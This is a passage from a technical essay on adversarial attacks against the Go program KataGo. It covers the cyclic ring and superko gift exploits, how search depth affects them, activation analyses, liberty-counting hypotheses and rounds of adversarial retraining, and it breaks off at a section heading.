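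The first step is the weakest, because twenty wins out of twenty are compatible with a true win rate as low as 83%, which would lower every later figure by about 120 points. The network would still be stronger than the best human at 128 visits, and by 4,096 visits the margin is too large for such errors to matter. For networks from December 2023 and May 2024, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

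### What the adversary's own search contributes

Giving the adversary more than 600 visits does not help it against a victim that uses 4,096, and may even hurt it. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports a similar test with three later adversaries, each against a retrained victim using 512 visits. These adversaries won between 55% and 91% of their games with 64 visits and still won between 13% and 29% without any search, so much of the strategy must be in the adversary's policy head.

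One likely reason that extra search does not help the adversary is that it plans as if the victim does not search, so further visits improve its plan against that assumed victim and not the searching one it actually plays.

The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more. This might mean that KataGo judges rings better with more search, but Wang and colleagues list three other possible explanations. More search makes KataGo less like the player that the adversary's search assumes, and less like the opponents the adversary trained against. KataGo might also build fewer rings. They compare this last possibility to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, even if she is bad at telling which are poisonous.

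There is good evidence for the first of these. Wang and colleagues tested an older version of the adversary, trained against victims with at most 256 visits. Its win rate fell as the victim's visits increased when it used the usual search, but it won every game when it used the recursive search, which runs the victim's full search to predict each reply.

At a million visits the recursive search is too expensive to run in full, so they examined individual positions instead. In a set of 50 games at that level, the adversary lost nine. In five of the nine it had already trapped a ring and had a theoretically won game, but then made a mistake that let KataGo escape. The researchers went back to the last winning position in each of the five and let the adversary simulate a victim with some search:

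| Visits in the simulated victim | Positions where the adversary found the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 0 of 5 |
| 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 100 | 3 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 of 5 |
| 10,000 | 4 of 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 5 |

If the adversary had won all five games, its total would have been 46 of 50, or 92%. That is an upper limit, because finding one good move does not guarantee finding the rest. But much of the fall from 97% to 82% may come from the adversary's crude model of its opponent, and only part from better judgement by KataGo. The same may apply to the 72% at ten million visits.

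Simulating 100 visits for each of the adversary's 600 visits would add about 60,000 visits per move, far fewer than the victim's million. Wang and colleagues recommend this for future tests against victims that search deeply.

### Judging the decisive positions

Giving KataGo the same position with different numbers of visits shows the effect of search more directly, because the adversary plays no part in the result. A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each where it could still have won. He chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear. The team then checked which move KataGo ranked first as they increased the number of visits. They counted a move as inconclusive if it only postponed the decision, for instance by making a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer.

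| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

The first row reflects how the expert chose the games, but the rest is good evidence that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. Ten hand-picked positions are too few to estimate how often it does so. Even at 50,000 visits, about 400 times what it needs to play at a superhuman level, KataGo still ranked another move above the winning one in half of the positions.

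These games came from the older adversary. The finished adversary decided the fight earlier in games it won against ten million visits. In 25 games from each group, KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.36 moves before the ring was captured with less search and 8.36 moves before with more. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Selection could explain part of it, since a victim that searches deeply will lose mainly to well-hidden traps. Wang and colleagues think this effect is small because the adversary wins most of its games. More probably, the adversary learned to set longer traps while training against victims with more search.

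In six of the games with less search, KataGo's last chance to play a winning move came only three moves before the capture. It got none of these six right at 5,000 visits, two at 50,000, four at 250,000 and five at 500,000. It chose a losing move in the sixth at a million visits and found a winning one only at 2.5 million. A human player would normally see a capture three moves away, so depth alone cannot explain the difficulty.

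In the hardest test, Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that the finished adversary had won against a victim with a million visits. They gave KataGo a billion visits in each position, and it chose a losing move in all five. The positions are harder than average, because a million visits had already failed in them. But the result rules out more search as a practical fix for this network unless computers become enormously faster.

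### Why the search overlooks the saving move

KataGo's search formula shows how a thousandfold increase in visits can achieve so little. It gives each move a bonus proportional to the move's prior, and it starts an untried move at the current position's value minus a penalty. The penalty grows to its full size as the search tries the more likely moves.

Suppose that only one move saves the ring and the policy head gives it a prior of 0.002. Set the constant in front of the bonus to 1 and the full penalty to 0.2, and let all the other moves look equally good, with value $V$. These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements from a game. After $N$ visits at this position, the score of the untried saving move is

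$$V-0.2+0.002\sqrt{N}$$

The other moves have shared the visits in proportion to their priors, so a move with prior $P$ has had about $PN$ of them. Its bonus is about $P\sqrt{N}/(PN)=1/\sqrt{N}$. The search first tries the saving move when its score catches up with the others:

$$0.002\sqrt{N}-0.2\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Writing $x$ for $\sqrt{N}$ and multiplying both sides by $x$ gives $0.002x^2-0.2x-1\ge 0$, so

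$$x\;\ge\;\frac{0.2+\sqrt{0.04+0.008}}{0.004}\approx 104.8,\qquad N\approx 11{,}000$$

KataGo is superhuman at 128 visits, but in this example its search does not explore the saving move until about 11,000 visits.

The required number of visits is roughly the square of the ratio of the penalty to the prior, so a prior ten times smaller raises it from 11,000 to about a million. It also depends on KataGo's settings. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* lists a maximum penalty of 0.1 at the current position among its victims' settings. That limit would reduce 11,000 to about 3,400.

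The search can try the saving move once and still reject it, because the same value head evaluates the resulting position. If the value head already rates the ring as safe, a move that protects it looks like a wasted turn. If it rates the position after the saving move 0.05 lower than the alternatives, the search keeps returning to the move only until the move's bonus falls to about 0.05. By the formula, the move gets about 38 visits out of a million, or 125 out of ten million.

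The saving move also can't make up the difference by having a higher value. A certain win is worth only 1, so if KataGo already rates its position at 0.98, no move can improve on that by more than 0.02. The search will prefer the saving move only once the values of the other moves drop, which won't happen until it finds that the opponent can capture the ring.

KataGo's search also predicts the opponent's moves with its own policy head, which gives low priors to moves that attack a group it evaluates as safe. Suppose capturing the ring takes three attacking moves and each gets 1% of the visits at its position. Only one visit in a million reaches the end of that sequence. All the shorter sequences stop at positions where the ring is still on the board, and the value head again evaluates it as safe.

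Once a sequence reaches the capture, the value head evaluates a board without the ring, and the search quickly sends more visits to the attack. But this refutes only one of KataGo's careless moves. There may be dozens of others, each with its own branch of the tree, and the search may have to find the capture again in each branch before it ranks the saving move first. Threats elsewhere on the board make this worse by adding moves before the capture.

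This account explains why a capture three moves away can take hundreds of thousands of visits to find. It does not show whether the network stores a conclusion about rings or miscounts their liberties. In either case the value head is wrong until the capture, so the search corrects the error only when it reaches that point. In most of the ten positions, the program's first choice switched from a losing move to a winning one and stayed there, as the cached-pattern reading predicts. But steadily improving estimates could also produce a sudden switch, and the researchers recorded only which move ranked first. A better test would plot the estimated chance of winning against the number of visits, for rings and for open chains in equally close races.

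### What the search could have taught the network

The search that trained the 2022 network probably did not find the moves that would have saved it from the cyclic attack. David Wu told Wang and colleagues that in the large public training run that produced the network, full searches used 1,500 visits and quick ones 250. At 1,600 visits, KataGo still chose a losing move every time in the ten decisive positions. The network's weakness therefore seems not to be a failure of distillation, in which a network doesn't learn what search has found.

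If the search misses the refutation, the network cannot learn it by imitating the search. KataGo forces some unlikely moves into its self-play searches, but this helps little, because those moves count towards the training target only if they turn out well, which depends largely on the value head's evaluation. The attack alone therefore does not show that the network failed to learn something the search had found.

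Training the network on deeper searches might have worked better. With 500,000 visits, the search would have given the right answer in eight of the ten positions, but each training example would have taken more than 300 times as much computation. Self-play would also have had to produce such positions.

The passing attack is a better candidate for a gap between teacher and student. Since 32 visits are enough to prevent the early pass, the 1,500-visit teacher would presumably have avoided it too. But distillation may not have lost anything even here, because if self-play hardly ever produced boards full of hopeless stones, the network had little or no training on the teacher's moves in those positions. To show a loss, we would need positions from the training games in which the search found the right move and the network still did not learn it.

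Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, looked for positions where shallow and deep search give different results. They added two moves to a board, chosen to mislead KataGo. These moves hardly changed the winning chance KataGo estimated with 800 visits, but they led it to play badly with fewer than 50.

Wang and colleagues object that this could not happen in a real game. KataGo's network receives the recent moves as well as the board, and the altered history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who could make KataGo play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

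This criticism of the attack is right, but it matters less for the question of what the network knows, because a network that worked out the consequences of a position should handle a strange one. Even so, the false history makes the errors hard to interpret, since the network may be reacting to the history and not to the stones. The method also relies on KataGo with 800 visits to judge which changes are harmless, so it is good at finding errors that a moderate search corrects but would miss errors that the 800-visit search also makes, such as those the cyclic attack exploits.

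Searching directly for difficult positions takes less compute than training an adversary. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) makes this point about the attack on KataGo, which needed compute-intensive tree search. The paper proposes MADRID, which looks for a variety of situations in which a program does badly, without training an opponent. In Go, such a method would have to check that each position could arise from KataGo's own moves, to avoid the problem in Lan's design.

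*Belief-Guided Decision Making with Uncertainty Gating in the Game of Go* (Yaghoubi, Bastanfard and Jalilvand, 2026) aims to make the network less dependent on search. It adds a second output, a "belief head", and a gate that filters out moves about which the policy head is overconfident, and it reports much better results in play without search. Whether this would help against the cyclic attack depends on what the belief head learns from. If it learns from the same kind of self-play, it could be just as confident about rings as the policy head.

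### Beating an adversary compared with beating a copy

Go programs play better with more search, so some improvement against the adversary is unsurprising. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* proposes a standard for how much improvement to expect, called *inference-compute robustness*. Inference compute is the computation a program does while playing, as opposed to during training. As the victim's visits increase, the test compares how fast its win rate rises against the adversary with how fast it rises against a copy of the victim whose visits stay fixed. If the victim needs clearly more search to overcome the adversary than to overcome its copy, it is not robust in this sense.

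In this test, every defended network needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat itself. But some weaker attacks quickly became less effective as the victim searched more, including one whose win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096.

A rough version of the same comparison is possible for the 2022 network. On the Elo scale, a win rate $w$ corresponds to a lead of

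$$d=400\log_{10}\frac{w}{1-w}$$

The original cyclic adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, equivalent to a lead of 623 Elo points, and 72% at ten million visits, a lead of 164. KataGo therefore gained about 459 points from a 2,441-fold increase in search, or 41 points per doubling. In ordinary play, an earlier KataGo network gained about 148 points per doubling (834 points from a 50-fold increase), according to the estimate behind the 128-visit threshold. Each doubling thus helped less than a third as much against the adversary. Allowing for uncertainty in the 72% figure only widens the 41 points to a range of 30 to 50.

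The real ratio could be less extreme, because the two figures cover different ranges, the benefit of search in ordinary play may shrink at very high visits, and using 1,024 threads weakened KataGo somewhat in the ten-million-visit games. However, the test counts every game the adversary loses as a success for the victim, including games it loses because it models its opponent as playing without search. An adversary that modelled its victim better would probably make the gain from extra search look even smaller.

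## The network's estimates and activations on cyclic positions

KataGo's moves cannot show whether its network stores a false conclusion about rings or miscounts their liberties. The numbers the network computes while choosing a move are more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues tracked the victim's estimated chance of winning through whole games. They then examined the network's activations on pairs of nearly identical boards, only one of which contains a closed ring.

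### Estimates during a lost game

In games it goes on to lose, the victim typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then drops sharply, often one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Wang and colleagues measured the value head's error as $-\ln q$, the quantity that KataGo's training minimises for that head, where $q$ is the probability given to the eventual winner. An even estimate scores 0.69. An estimate of 99% scores 0.01 if it favours the eventual winner and 4.6 if it favours the loser. In games that the adversary won against a victim with 4,096 visits, the average error stays above the level of KataGo's self-play games until 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is compatible with a collapse in the victim's estimate just before the capture, if play usually continues for a while afterwards.

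A large error early in the game does not mean that KataGo misjudged the board. In the game described earlier, Black was far ahead and could still have saved its ring until move 189, so 99% was a reasonable estimate for a player who would go on to defend the ring. KataGo is clearly wrong later, when its estimate is still near 99% although the ring can no longer escape.

The value head might still be right about self-play, because the copy of KataGo that is attacking may also overlook the capture. To check, we could have KataGo finish both sides of games containing a ring that correct play would capture. If the ring's owner usually won, the fault would lie in the games that supplied the training labels. But if the attacker usually captured the ring, the network would be mispredicting the results it was trained to predict.

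In some games the victim's estimate swings wildly before it settles on a loss. Wang and colleagues show a randomly selected game in which this happens between moves 248 and 272, during a *ko* fight. A ko is a shape in which the players could retake a single stone from each other forever. Because the rules forbid repeating a position, a player must move elsewhere before retaking, so the two sides alternate captures every few moves. Some movement in the estimate is natural, because the fate of a large group can depend on who wins the ko. But a good judge would have allowed for that from the start, and the swings suggest that the victim's estimate depended on which side had just taken the stone.

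The adversary's estimates in the same games change much more slowly and are less confident than the victim's. This is only weak evidence that the adversary reads rings better, because it has also learned how often this victim blunders.

A network's estimated chance of winning does not show which stones it has misjudged. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined this using a smaller network of the same convolutional type, trained on a million games between strong human players. They had it predict the final owner of each point, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and ran it on 24 of the original cyclic adversary's games. In their example, the network predicts that Black will own the ring that White is about to capture. Its mean squared error on the rings was 2.58. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would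 have given an error of 1, so the network predicted the wrong owner with high confidence for most of these stones. Because it was trained on human games, the result shows that self-play is not necessary for this error, although the network was much weaker than KataGo.

### One stone that closes the ring

A convolutional network turns the board into a stack of grids called *channels*, each with one number for every point. Each layer computes new channels from earlier ones, and the numbers in these channels are the network's *activations*. In the 2022 network, each layer that Wang and colleagues compared has 256 channels. They numbered these layers from 1 to 41.

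They built four pairs of positions, changing as little as possible within each pair, and ran the network on them without search:

| Source of the position | Change within the pair | State of the large group |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed by hand | Stones change colour, which closes or breaks the ring | Dead |
| A game between a human expert and KataGo | One stone changes colour, which closes or breaks the ring | Dead |
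| Adapted from a game against the adversary | One stone moves by one point, which closes the ring or leaves a gap that Black could still close | Alive |
| The same game, with the near-ring already broken | The most recent move changes, which has no effect on the ring | No closed ring in either position |

In the first three pairs, the change does not affect which groups are safe, how many liberties they have or what the best next moves are, and it changes the score by a point at most. Yet many KataGo networks evaluate the two boards very differently in both the hand-made pair and the pair from the human expert's game. This is good evidence that closing the ring causes the misjudgement, because the large group is equally dead on both boards.

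It is less clear when the network counts a ring as closed. In the typical win described earlier, the victim misjudged a group that was still one stone short of a ring, and the team's Go expert suspected that the network treats such a group as a ring. That would make sense if the network has learned to treat stones as connected when the opponent cannot easily separate them. In the third pair, Black could still fill the gap, so the contrast may be weaker than it appears.

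### From layer 25 to layer 26

At layer 25, the activations are fairly similar with and without the ring. At layer 26, two or three channels differ strongly across the entire board, not only near the changed stone. The two clearest are M4 and K15, named after their places in the researchers' plots. The same channels stand out in the hand-made pair and in the pair from the human expert's game, and more faintly when the ring is alive. They don't stand out in the fourth pair, where the change doesn't involve a ring.

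Layer 26 computes its values from earlier layers, so those layers must already differ between the two boards, even if the difference is too small or too spread out to notice. KataGo's pooling, which averages over the board and feeds the result back to every point, may explain the whole-board change. It could turn a slight difference in many places into a large one everywhere.

Wang and colleagues also compared nine checkpoints, the 2022 network plus four earlier and four later ones, on the ring from the human expert's game. The last two had trained on cyclic positions, and they differ from the 2022 network much more than any of the others do. If further training in general caused the differences, the earliest checkpoint should differ from the 2022 network about as much as the final one, cp580, because each is about 1.02 billion training steps away from it.

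The differences are small up to about layer 11, grow from around layer 16, and become sharp around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, retraining changes M4 and K15 in much the same way as breaking the ring does. Because the networks diverge before layer 26, Wang and colleagues say these channels may be only the part of the network most affected by the problem, rather than its cause. Comparing the same checkpoints on ordinary positions would show whether the changes from layer 16 onwards are specific to rings.

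### What the channels might represent

M4 and K15 might register how safe the large group looks or who is winning, rather than detect the ring itself. Breaking the ring changes KataGo's evaluation, and so does retraining, so any channel that carries the evaluation would change in both comparisons. It would also respond more faintly to a living ring, because, as Wang and colleagues suggest, that group is alive whether or not the ring creates an illusion. They also found that the sign of the activations depends on whose turn it is, as expected of a signal meaning "good for the player to move".

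The fourth pair does not rule this out, because its change affects neither the ring nor the state of the game. A better control would change the evaluation by the same amount without involving a ring, such as by removing an ordinary group's second eye. If M4 and K15 responded to that too, they would be part of KataGo's general evaluation.

These channels could also have stood out by chance, because the researchers chose them from about 10,500 in layers 1 to 41 by looking at plots of a few positions. But the same two channels recur in three pairs and in the comparison between networks, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

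None of this shows that the channels cause the wrong estimate. The missing test is *activation patching*, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another:

1. Run the network on the position with the broken ring and save M4 and K15 at layer 26.
2. Run it on the position with the closed ring, but replace those two channels with the saved ones.
3. See how far the estimate moves towards its value for the broken ring.

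If the estimate moved most of the way, the channels would carry the error from the earlier layers to the value head, whereas they would be a side effect if it hardly moved. The researchers should also patch randomly chosen channels, and patch M4 and K15 in ordinary positions, to test whether the effect is specific to these channels and to rings. Wang and colleagues changed the input and compared the activations, but did not report changing the activations themselves.

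### Wu's explanation

David Wu gave his explanation in a 2023 comment, under the name polytope, replying to the LessWrong essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The essay's author doubted that rings could be the full explanation, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it.

Wu answered that this points to the ring itself as the cause. He had taken many positions in which the adversary was exploiting KataGo and edited them to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the misjudgement went away. Whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group made no consistent difference. These edits rule out the simplest version of the cached-pattern explanation, in which the network assumes that any large group surrounding an enemy group is safe.

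He then proposed the double counting described earlier as the mechanism. Each convolution in KataGo combines information only from a point and its immediate neighbours, so an easy way to count liberties would be to pass running totals from stone to stone along the chain in each direction. If a stone receives a total of three liberties from the east and has one of its own, the total passed west is four. This method works for any chain that branches without closing on itself, but not for a ring.

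Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings are common in self-play. Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. A counting method that also worked for large rings would use more of the network's capacity for very little benefit. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation, or at least its combination of convolution and scarce data, was broadly right.

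*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* describes Wu's proposal as the network judging whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on larger groups. This omits the role of topology in Wu's account, where a closed chain should cause trouble even if it is shorter than an open chain that causes none. The paper also found that a network built on a transformer instead of convolutions is vulnerable, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation.

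### A worked example of double counting

The ring from the earlier diagram shows how such a count could go wrong. This is an illustration of Wu's idea and not a measurement of KataGo. Give White the ring's bottom-left corner:

```
O O O O O O O O
O 1 2 3 4 5 6 O
O X X X X X X O
O X a O O b X O
O X O e O O X O
O X O O O O X O
O O X X X X X O
O O O O O O O O
```

Black's 18-stone ring is now an open chain of 17 stones. The inner white group is still enclosed, because stones do not connect diagonally. Black still has eight liberties, and the race to capture is the same as before.

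Suppose the network has credited every liberty to one stone, and let $\ell_i$ be the number credited to stone $i$. At each step, every stone passes on what it has received from either side. After $t$ steps, the count at stone $i$ is

$$C_i(t)=\ell_i+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell_{i-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ell_{i+k}$$

On the open chain, the terms beyond the two ends are zero, so the count reaches eight and stays there. On the ring, stone $i+18$ is stone $i$ again, and the sums keep growing. For the stone below point 3, with the shared liberty a credited to the stone on its left and b to the stone on its right, the counts are:

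| Steps | Open chain | Closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 18 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 8 | 24 |
| 40 | 8 | 40 |

The 2022 network has more than enough layers for 40 steps. After $t$ steps, the average count over the stones of a ring of length $n$ is $(2t+1)/n$ times the true number, so a shorter ring should produce a larger overestimate. A trained network might not follow this formula, because each layer learns its own weights and some might stop adding or limit the total. But if the overestimate varied with the length of the ring, that would suggest this type of error.

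### Difficulties for the counting explanation

Wu built marks for low liberty counts into the network's input, so the input includes the correct count for a ring close to capture. Yet the victim's estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, so a miscount cannot be the only problem at that stage. The network may give too little weight to the marks, or it may pass along other signs of safety, such as nearby space for eyes, that also accumulate around the ring. Comparing rings and open chains that both have exactly two liberties would separate these errors from a failure to count.

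The adversary's early wins showed that large groups can also cause trouble when they don't form rings. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, add that Go programs in general occasionally fail to detect that a very large group can be captured on the next move, and that KataGo's liberty marks reduce this problem.

Eyes offer a sharper test of whether the procedure is local. Players call an eye *false* when the stones around it do not all connect nearby, so that an attacker can capture some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. In a ring, those stones may connect, or reach another eye, the long way round, which makes the eye real. A network that evaluated eyes locally would classify such an eye as false and underestimate the ring. If it also double-counted liberties, it would make the opposite error too, overestimating the same kind of group. We would not expect a network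 that had simply stored "rings are safe" to underestimate a ring because of its eyes. Wu's handwritten training positions include rings with different numbers of these apparently false eyes, so suitable examples already exist.

### A faulty algorithm or a store of patterns

Another comment in the LessWrong discussion compares two ways of counting a group's liberties. One collects all the empty points next to the group and counts each once. The other starts at a stone and adds up the liberties of its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, without going straight back to the previous stone. The second method works for a ring only if it also keeps track of the points already visited. Programmers often forget this check, so their code fails on loops even though it works on branching structures. The commenter offered this as a guess, without direct evidence.

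If KataGo's network does count this way, it computes liberties in the sense used earlier rather than recalling stored positions, since it works from the stones and empty points on the board and can handle chains it has never seen. But the procedure assumes that chains do not close into large rings, and training did little to correct that assumption. Like an error from a cached pattern, the resulting error would come from relying on a regularity in self-play games that an opponent can break.

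It is still possible that the network stored the conclusion that closed rings usually survive. Wu's figure of 0.1% is an upper limit, but it would amount to 57,000 of the 57 million games, enough for the network to learn this if the rings' owners usually won. To distinguish a stored conclusion from double counting, researchers could vary the ring's length and its number of liberties separately. A stored conclusion could leave the estimate almost unchanged until the ring looked unfamiliar, whereas double counting should produce errors that change with both length and liberties.

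*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn* (2023) breaks a Go value network's output into contributions from small combinations of stones and asks professional players to interpret them. Some combinations fit what the players know about good shape, but others confuse them. In one position, a group of three stones counts strongly for White, while another group that shares two of those stones counts strongly for Black. The breakdown describes how the output depends on the stones, not how the network computes it, so these results don't establish that the network stores odd shape patterns. A correct liberty count, broken down in this way, would also produce many separate terms.

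### Looking for the count inside the network

A *linear probe* could test Wu's account more directly. As *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, this is a simple classifier that tries to read a concept from a network's activations. For each possible answer $k$, it learns a vector $w_k$ and computes the score

$$l_k=w_k^{\top}g$$

where $g$ is the list of activations. The probe then picks the answer with the highest score. Here the answers would be liberty counts. Researchers could train the probe on open chains and then apply it to rings, layer by layer. If Wu is right, the count it reads should be correct in early layers and rise above the true number as information travels round the ring. If it stayed correct while the value head was still wrong, the network would be counting properly and misusing the result.

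Ju and colleagues used a similar method for ladders, the long sequences of threats that can run across the whole board. They froze their convolutional network and trained a new output to predict whether the threatened stones escape. The new output was right in 59% of cases. Half the examples were escapes, but uncertain answers counted as wrong, so 59% is not directly comparable with guessing. A poor score may also mean either that the network lacks the information or that it holds the information in a form the new output cannot use.

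Nobody seems to have published such a test of rings inside KataGo. In the LessWrong discussion, Haoxing Du, a researcher who had studied the policy network of another Go program, Leela Zero, said she had not looked at the cyclic attack. A group in a training programme at the research organisation Redwood had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting. Du thought a rough explanation of the attack would probably not be hard to find.

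Work on chess networks has gone further. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes how McGrath and colleagues used probes to find where and when during training AlphaZero's chess network came to represent concepts such as having both bishops. Jenner and colleagues found that the network of Leela, a chess program, computes some future moves without search. The 2026 paper uses *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network and measuring what changes. It cites earlier work that used ablation to study how one small component suppresses aimless knight moves. When KataGo evaluates rings, a probe could locate the inflated count, if there is one, and ablation or patching could then show whether the value head relies on it.

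## Retraining on adversarial positions and games

Retraining a network and observing its play tests what it has learned, which a probe could also test by examining its activations. A group with no liberties is captured whatever its shape, so a network that learned from examples how capture applies to rings should also judge new rings correctly. If it learned only the examples, it should keep losing to rings that differ from them.

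KataGo's developers added adversarial positions to the program's regular training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports a similar experiment with a much larger share of adversarial games. The test in both cases was whether a newly trained adversary could still beat the retrained program.

Testing a retrained network against a new adversary is harsher than testing it on a random sample of rings. A network that judges 99 out of every 100 new rings correctly would score well on the random sample, but an adversary can choose which ring to build and needs only one that the network misjudges. A new loss therefore shows that the network has not fully learned to handle rings. Judging how much it has learned also requires knowing how hard the new adversary was to train and how much its rings differ from those the network trained on.

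### Ring positions in KataGo's self-play

KataGo's developers often deal with known weaknesses by starting some self-play games from chosen positions. In 2023, about 14% of self-play games began from positions that self-play would otherwise rarely reach. For example, early versions of KataGo misplayed a difficult corner opening called the Flying Dagger until the developers added positions from it.

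KataGo's developers applied the same remedy to rings in December 2022, at first using positions based on the original cyclic adversary's games. As online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, the share of training games that began from such positions rose from 0.08% to a few tenths of a percent.

KataGo still plays both sides of these games. But if a game starts with the ring already in danger, the capture may be close enough for the search to find, and the result then gives the value head a correct example. The original cyclic adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the retrained networks eventually defended well against it.

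Researchers then *fine-tuned* the adversary, meaning they kept training it against a new victim instead of starting from random parameters. The table shows what happened over the next year and a half. Except in the first row, the third column counts only the training added for each attack.

| Victim | Adversary | Added training (V100 GPU-days) | Victim's visits | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
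| 2022 network | Original cyclic | 2,223 (from random parameters) | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network | Fine-tuned cyclic | 1,155 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network | Gift (not cyclic) | 1,697 | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 network | "Continuous" cyclic | 1,098 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | "Continuous" cyclic | the same | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | "Big" cyclic | 293 | 4,096 | 75% |
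| May 2024 network | "Big" cyclic | the same | 65,536 | 56% |

The continuous adversary is so named because the researchers kept replacing its victim with KataGo's latest network over several months of training. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from this adversary and from the gift adversary to the training data. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. At 512 visits, the gift adversary's win rate had dropped from 91% to zero, with no wins in 200 games. The continuous adversary's win rate also fell in fewer training steps than the original adversary's had.

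KataGo may have improved faster because it had learned something about rings in general, which made the next kind easier to learn. Ring positions also made up a larger share of games by then, which may be the reason instead.

Whatever KataGo had learned did not extend to the big adversary's rings, which are longer and larger than the original ones. The researchers trained this adversary for 293 GPU-days, starting from the one that had attacked the May 2023 network. They stopped while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim with deep search had come to require too much compute.

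Each network in the table had more adversarial training than the one before. Measured by training examples since December 2022, the December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much as the May 2023 network, and the May 2024 network 4.7 times as much. Yet the best cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits rose from 47% to 65% and then 75%. This shows that more of the same training did not steadily fix the weakness, though the later networks were not necessarily weaker against rings, because each adversary had a different course of training.

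The big adversary also won games against older networks. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network with 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the continuous adversary, which had trained against that network. So the weakness to big rings already existed in December 2023, and five more months of training with new ring positions added did not remove it.

Some evidence suggests that the training made attacks harder to find. The continuous adversary builds almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary varied it. The researchers suspect that KataGo's training had removed many of the other options.

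*Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, follows some of these games move by move. In one, the May 2024 network, using 65,536 visits, closed a big ring at move 198, when the ring was already beyond saving. The adversary captured it at move 233. The adversary had connected some of its surrounding stones to give them more liberties. This may matter because a victim that can't escape by quickly capturing those stones has to notice the danger much earlier.

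### The gift attack

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. Hoping to find a different kind of attack, the researchers started training from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, before its play had converged on rings. The resulting attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for nothing.

It relies on *superko*, the rule against repeating a board position. In this constructed example, X is the victim and O is the adversary. Points a and c are empty, and the X stones on the right belong to a living group. The O stones belong to a large group that has one eye elsewhere and needs a second to live.

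```
O O O X X
O a X c X
O O O X X
```

If the victim plays c, it connects the X stone in the middle to its other stones, and the O group cannot make its second eye here. KataGo instead does the following:

1. The victim plays a. Its two stones in the middle row now have one liberty left, at c.
2. The adversary plays c and captures both.
3. The adversary's new stone has only one liberty, so the victim would like to capture it by playing in the middle again. That would restore the exact board from before the first step, and the superko rule forbids it.
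4. The victim plays elsewhere, and the adversary fills the middle point. Point a is now an eye, so the group that was dead is alive.

The victim's first move would be pointless even if the victim could recapture, because recapturing would restore the position before that move but with the adversary to play, as if the victim had passed. Late in a game a pass may lose no points, which perhaps explains why KataGo rates the gift as harmless.

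In one of the games on the website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered a gift of two stones at move 206, when doing so was not yet dangerous. At move 263 the adversary made one eye for a large dead group, and KataGo's gift at move 344 gave the group its second eye. Another gift on the other side of the board at move 366 decided the game, which the adversary won by 10.5 points.

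In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of their work, David Wu reported that changing the superko rule, which KataGo receives as input, made no difference to the network's predictions in these positions. The predictions should have changed, because the correct evaluation depends on which version of the rule is used. Under one version, a position counts as repeated only if the same player is also to move, and in the example that version would let the victim recapture.

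This test keeps the stones the same and changes only the rule, and the passing attack lacks a test like it. The result is good evidence for cached patterns, at least in this situation. The network had trained under superko rules, and its input marks moves that superko currently forbids, but its evaluation of the gift did not take the rule into account. Double counting around a ring cannot be the cause, because the shape is small and has no ring.

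Wu's explanation is that the type of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes come up in ordinary games, but usually the moves were played in a different order, so recapturing is legal. The network has therefore seen these shapes many times, but hardly ever when recapturing was illegal. Wu describes the result as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and value heads, which search can correct more easily than an error about a ring. The adversary's win rate drops steeply once the victim has more than 1,024 visits.

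KataGo's training against rings did not create this weakness. Wu gave older networks positions from the gift adversary's games, and they misjudged those positions too. The adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits, probably just because the adversary had specialised in steering the December 2023 network into such positions.

The gift attack no longer works on the May 2024 network. The network may now take the superko rule into account, or it may have learned to avoid this shape under any rule. Repeating Wu's test on the newer network would distinguish these explanations.

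### Nine rounds of attack and defence

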